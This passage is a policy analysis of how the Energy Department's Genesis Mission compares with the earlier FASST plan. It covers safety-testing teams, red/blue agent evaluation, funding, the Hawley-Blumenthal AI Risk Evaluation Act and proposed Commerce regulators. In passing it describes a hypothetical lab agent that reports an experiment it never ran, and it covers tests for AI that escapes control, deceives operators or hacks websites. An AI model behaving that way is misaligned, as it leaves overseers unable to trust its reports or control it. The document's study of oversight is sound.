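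The models are more specialised than the "frontier-class" ones the department described in 2024. Trump asked for "domain-specific foundation models", and ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early teams working on subjects such as the power grid, nuclear plants, fusion and biology. For general-purpose work, laboratory staff often use other developers' models. They have run Meta's Llama 3.3 on Aurora, Argonne's exascale computer, and written add-ons for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

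This choice affects safety research. The department had expected to learn about emergent behaviours by building very large models, and laboratories that borrow such models give up much of that insight.

Genesis has much the same applications as FASST. Its challenges include designing materials, planning the power grid and speeding up fusion. The NNSA is handling the security-related challenges separately, so the department's public documents contain little about them.

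### What remains of the safety work?

| Planned or required under FASST | Counterpart in Genesis by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing the laboratories' own models | Yes, through a dedicated team |
| Uncertainty research | Yes, including automated checks |
| Formal verification | None evident |
| Secure data and computing | Yes, with detailed duties in the executive order |
| Red-teaming | Automated tools for the laboratories' own models |
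| Tools for responsible release | Partly, through standard descriptions of each model |
| Alignment research | None evident |
| A taxonomy of AI risks | None evident |
| Tests for help with weapons | None evident; the NNSA had its own programme |

The department had promised testing and validation in its 2024 description of FASST. Manchin and Murkowski added requirements for alignment research, responsible release and the taxonomy in their bill. The parts that came back are therefore closer to the department's plan than to the senators'.

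#### Protecting the platform

Most of the safeguards in Trump's order are meant to prevent theft and spying. The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, suppliers and cybersecurity. Outside researchers must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, and the Secretary must set up procedures for vetting anyone who wants to use the platform. In March 2026 a group of experts from across the department was still working on a plan for cybersecurity and vetting.

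FASST's sponsors had asked for similar protections in the Senate bill, including trusted suppliers and reviews of foreign visitors. Fairly strong versions of these protections came back later through different rules.

Protecting a model from theft does not make its behaviour safe. Even if an automated laboratory has vetted every user and its cybersecurity keeps outsiders off the network, an AI agent running a furnace there could overheat it because the agent's training data came from a furnace of a different design. The agent could also report the result of an experiment it never ran. Conversely, a thief can steal a model that has passed every safety test.

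The two concerns overlap when an attacker tries to change how a model behaves. Trump required the department to track the origin of its data, which makes it harder to corrupt a model by inserting false records. But tracking origins would not reveal accidental errors in the data, or a model that learned the wrong patterns from good data.

Safe behaviour matters a good deal in Genesis because Trump wants AI to direct experiments and manufacturing. He told the Secretary to review the laboratories' robotic facilities and the "technical and operational standards needed" for them. Those standards could include safety limits, but he did not specifically ask for any.

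He also requires a yearly report on the platform's condition, users, scientific results and similar matters, but the report does not have to cover failed safety tests. Under the Senate's FASST bill, Congress would have received the AI risk programme's findings every year.

#### Testing the laboratories' models

Two of the consortium's teams do work that FASST's safety pillar would have covered. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley leads the evaluation team, which has nine named members. It is developing benchmarks for scientific models, including some for problems where nobody is sure of the correct answer. Its software runs a model on a set of tasks, measures its accuracy and flags strange answers, rare cases and broken constraints. A specialist then reviews the results.

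Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest leads the safety and security team, which has eight named members from three laboratories. They are building AI agents that inspect a model for its builders. One agent reads the model's code, design notes, weights and sample answers, and writes a file that the other agents use. Another estimates the uncertainty in the model's answers. "Red" agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, while "blue" agents defend the model. Another agent helps the builders understand why the model gave a particular output. The builders receive a report with suggested changes.

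Builders can run these checks on a laptop, or automatically as they change the code. This improves on a single test before release because builders can find a fault while it is still easy to fix. But a language model helps write the first file, and a mistake there could mislead the agents that rely on it. The report is also only advisory. ModCon does not specify any result that would require a team to stop work or restrict access to its model, though Hanke and colleagues had wanted the department to decide on such results before testing.

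The team says it aims to "guarantee" the safety and security of scientific AI, but its tools cannot do this because they search for weaknesses and may miss some.

ModCon's *Transformational AI and Data* lists "independent scientific evaluation, uncertainty quantification, drift adaptation, and assurance" among its research subjects. The consortium argues that companies are unlikely to do this research as fully and openly as the department's science needs. Assurance thus has a more official place in Genesis than in FASST, whose safety pillar did not include the word in its title.

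The laboratories' scientists also want AI to help with testing. When the consortium asked model teams which research tasks they most wanted AI to speed up, five named "adversarial evaluation", placing it third behind building surrogate models and writing code. Only a small number of teams had responded by then, so the ranking could change.

#### Models that keep changing

Drift occurs when new data gradually stop resembling the data a model learned from. The consortium has written software called APEIRON that detects drift and then starts further training. Carter and colleagues had wanted something similar for surrogates.

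Retraining creates a new problem for testers because their results apply only to the version they tested. If a model passes its safety tests on 1 January and is then retrained every week, the laboratory will be using the twelfth new version by the end of March. The automated checks could solve this if the team repeated them after every round of training and kept using the old version until the new one passed. The consortium has not published a rule that requires either step.

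The consortium is also preparing guidance on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. This guidance is the closest Genesis comes to FASST's promise to "predict and manage emergent behaviors", but it is meant to help teams use computing time efficiently. A formula that predicts average error well can also miss the sudden appearance of a dangerous ability.

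#### Tests that are missing

The consortium's published plans do not include tests of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. This matters little for a model of magnets, but one of the early teams is building foundation models of biological systems, which Hanke and colleagues had singled out as a concern. The NNSA or another office may be testing these models in secret, and the biology team may be leaving dangerous data out of its training set, but the public plans mention neither.

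The consortium asks developers to complete a "model card", a standard description of a model that includes its limitations, risks and safety considerations. It had collected more than 330 cards for models and agents by April 2026. Developers can use a card to warn users not to rely on a grid model during a storm, for instance. But a card can cover only what the developer knows, and completing one does not replace testing the model.

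### How much money went to Genesis?

The department announced the first large awards on 10 December 2025, totalling more than $320 million for AI in science. AIP's *FYI* reported that $30 million of this was for ModCon and $40 million for the American Science Cloud. That left about $250 million for 14 projects in robotics and automation and 37 awards for data and models.

Part of the money came from the 2025 budget law, which Republicans call the Working Families Tax Cut. Section 50404 gave the department $150 million to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and begin work on "self-improving" scientific models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists both this law and other appropriations as sources but doesn't give the share from each. Even if the department spent the full $150 million on these awards, at least $170 million came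 from elsewhere.

In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million for research projects. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. By July it had chosen 278 projects, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 18 more in October and a first-year total of 297.

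The 21 topics in the call included cybersecurity for AI-driven science, but not alignment or testing for dangerous abilities. After about six months, small projects face a decision on whether they may compete for more money. That decision depends on whether AI is likely to transform the research, and the department did not include a safety test in it.

The two sums add up to about $613 million, some of which will be spread over three years. That is roughly a quarter of what Manchin and Murkowski first proposed for a single year of FASST, and about twice the yearly sum in the House bill. The department could award this money, unlike the amounts in either proposal.

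The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that outside partners had promised more than $800 million in support. The total includes computing time, access to AI models and staff expertise as well as cash, so it is not comparable with an appropriation. The support also makes the laboratories more dependent on the AI industry.

Genesis has caused some tension over money within the department. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

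#### The share for assurance

The department has not published a separate figure for assurance funding in Genesis. The consortium's $30 million has to support six technical teams, two of which work on evaluation and safety, and three other groups, which handle data standards, scientific workflows and partnerships. If all nine shared the money equally, the evaluation and safety teams would get about $6.7 million together, but nothing suggests an equal split.

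The two teams received at most the full $30 million from that award, or about 9% of the December total. Other projects will also do some testing. The department said that its 37 data and model awards would produce AI that is "rigorously validated for scientific applications", so part of their cost is arguably spending on assurance.

### Is Genesis a continuation of FASST?

The best evidence of continuity with FASST is the people involved. Stevens, one of FASST's main architects, directs the consortium, and the Department of Energy lists him as the principal investigator for its $30 million award. Brandon Williams, who had sponsored the House bill, was head of the NNSA when Genesis began.

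The staff who test models are another link. Argonne's *Evaluation and Safety* names Franck Cappello as leader of the group that tested AuroraGPT, the laboratories' early language model. He now helps to lead the consortium's work on scientific workflows, and two members of his group, Neil Getty and Angel Yanguas-Gil, are on the consortium's evaluation team. None of the eight people on the safety and security team came from that group, so the continuity is stronger in scientific evaluation than in security.

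The wording points less clearly to FASST. The consortium's name and its goal of "self-improving" models echo the 2025 budget law, which also refers to an "American science cloud". When the department announced Genesis, it credited Trump's earlier AI order and his AI Action Plan but did not mention FASST. This omission proves little, because a new administration has obvious reasons not to credit its predecessor.

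The categories that Genesis shares with FASST do not prove much, because any large AI programme at the laboratories would need data, computers and models, and would probably involve the same 17 institutions. Genesis also has its own legal basis in Trump's order and in money that Congress provided after FASST ended.

The evidence suggests that laboratory scientists carried much of FASST's research plan into Genesis, a legally separate programme. It does not show a similar connection between Genesis and the Senate's AI risk programme. No part of Genesis is known to have taken over the Senate programme's taxonomy or its duty to evaluate AI systems in general.

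### A bill to make testing compulsory

The idea that the Energy Department should test commercial AI returned in a separate bill two months before Genesis. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Hawley had criticised the government's record on nuclear waste at the FASST hearing, but his bill would give the department far more power over AI than FASST's sponsors had proposed.

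The Secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. Developers would have to take part and hand over a system's code, training data and weights if the Secretary asked. Anyone who broke these rules could not release the system, even as a free download, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

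Testers would look for evidence that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, help an enemy or terrorist group, or threaten critical infrastructure. They would have to try to bypass its safeguards using methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. Where feasible, outside experts would also carry out classified assessments and "blind" ones. Each developer would get a report on its system's risks and safeguards.

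| | AI risk programme (2024) | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems relevant to the department's missions | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Access to private models | Only if the company agrees | Code, data and weights on request |
| Power to stop a release | None | Only if the developer does not comply |
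| Minimum fine | None | $1 million a day |
| Time to set up | 180 days, for FASST as a whole | 90 days |
| Money | Share of $2.4 billion a year in July, no stated sum in November | No stated sum |
| End date | None | After seven years, unless Congress renews it |

#### What the bill would not do

Hawley and Blumenthal would solve the 2024 programme's problem of access, because a company could not lawfully refuse to share its model.

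The bills would ban release only when a developer fails to participate or to provide information, so the department could not block a model because it is dangerous. A company that cooperates fully could still release its model even if testers find that the model readily helps terrorists. The department could recommend safeguards and report the finding to Congress, but Congress would have to pass another law to make the finding binding.

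The senators intended the programme partly as preparation for that next law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would have to include options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape human control. The senators mention nationalisation as one possibility.

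The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" would cause difficulty because it includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100. Testers would need to separate trivial errors from serious ones for their counts to be useful. The senators also want data on harm to labour markets, which a red team cannot measure by questioning a model.

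The computing threshold also leaves a gap, because it would exclude the small but dangerous biology models that the 2024 programme could have covered. The Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it in a joint resolution, and the technology could change before then.

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, but their bill does not mention its strongest qualification, the national laboratories and the NNSA, and its list of adverse incidents does not single out nuclear weapons. The Secretary could still use laboratory staff, and would almost certainly need them for classified work. There is little sign that the senators drew on FASST, since the two bills share a department and some concerns, such as deception, but hardly any wording.

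#### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, not to the energy committee that had approved FASST. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning against regulation that could slow innovation.

A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked public websites, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about existential risks the week before.

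House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### Three proposals for a Commerce Department regulator

By then attention had moved to three newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for advanced AI, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 Energy Department bill includes that last power.

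They differ on who would do the testing:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan would rely on independent verification organisations. She would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff would also rely on such organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release.

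The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the closest to Hawley and Blumenthal's idea of direct government testing. It goes further by requiring models to meet safety standards and covering models that companies use only internally. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department three months to set up its programme.

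Supporters of independent verifiers think such verifiers can adapt faster than legislation. In statements collected by Capitol Releases on an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could attract more verifiers and better methods. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, it could also reward lenient verifiers unless the regulator checks their work.

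#### Would the laboratories have a role?

Hashim and colleagues mention no testing role for the national laboratories in any of the three proposals. Their summary is short, so a proposal could still require the regulator to consult the Energy Department, but it shows that the laboratories are not central to any of the plans.

Commerce is a reasonable home for a general regulator, since its testing centre already has agreements with the leading developers.

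Nuclear weapons are the exception, because whichever proposal succeeded, private verifiers and Commerce employees would probably need the weapons laboratories' help to judge answers about bomb design.

A new regulator could arrange this under the 2024 agreement between the two departments, which already gives the Energy Department the lead on nuclear evaluations. But either department can withdraw, so a duty written into law would be more secure.

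Congress has little time left to pass the bills now before it, including Hawley and Blumenthal's. Any that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the next Congress.
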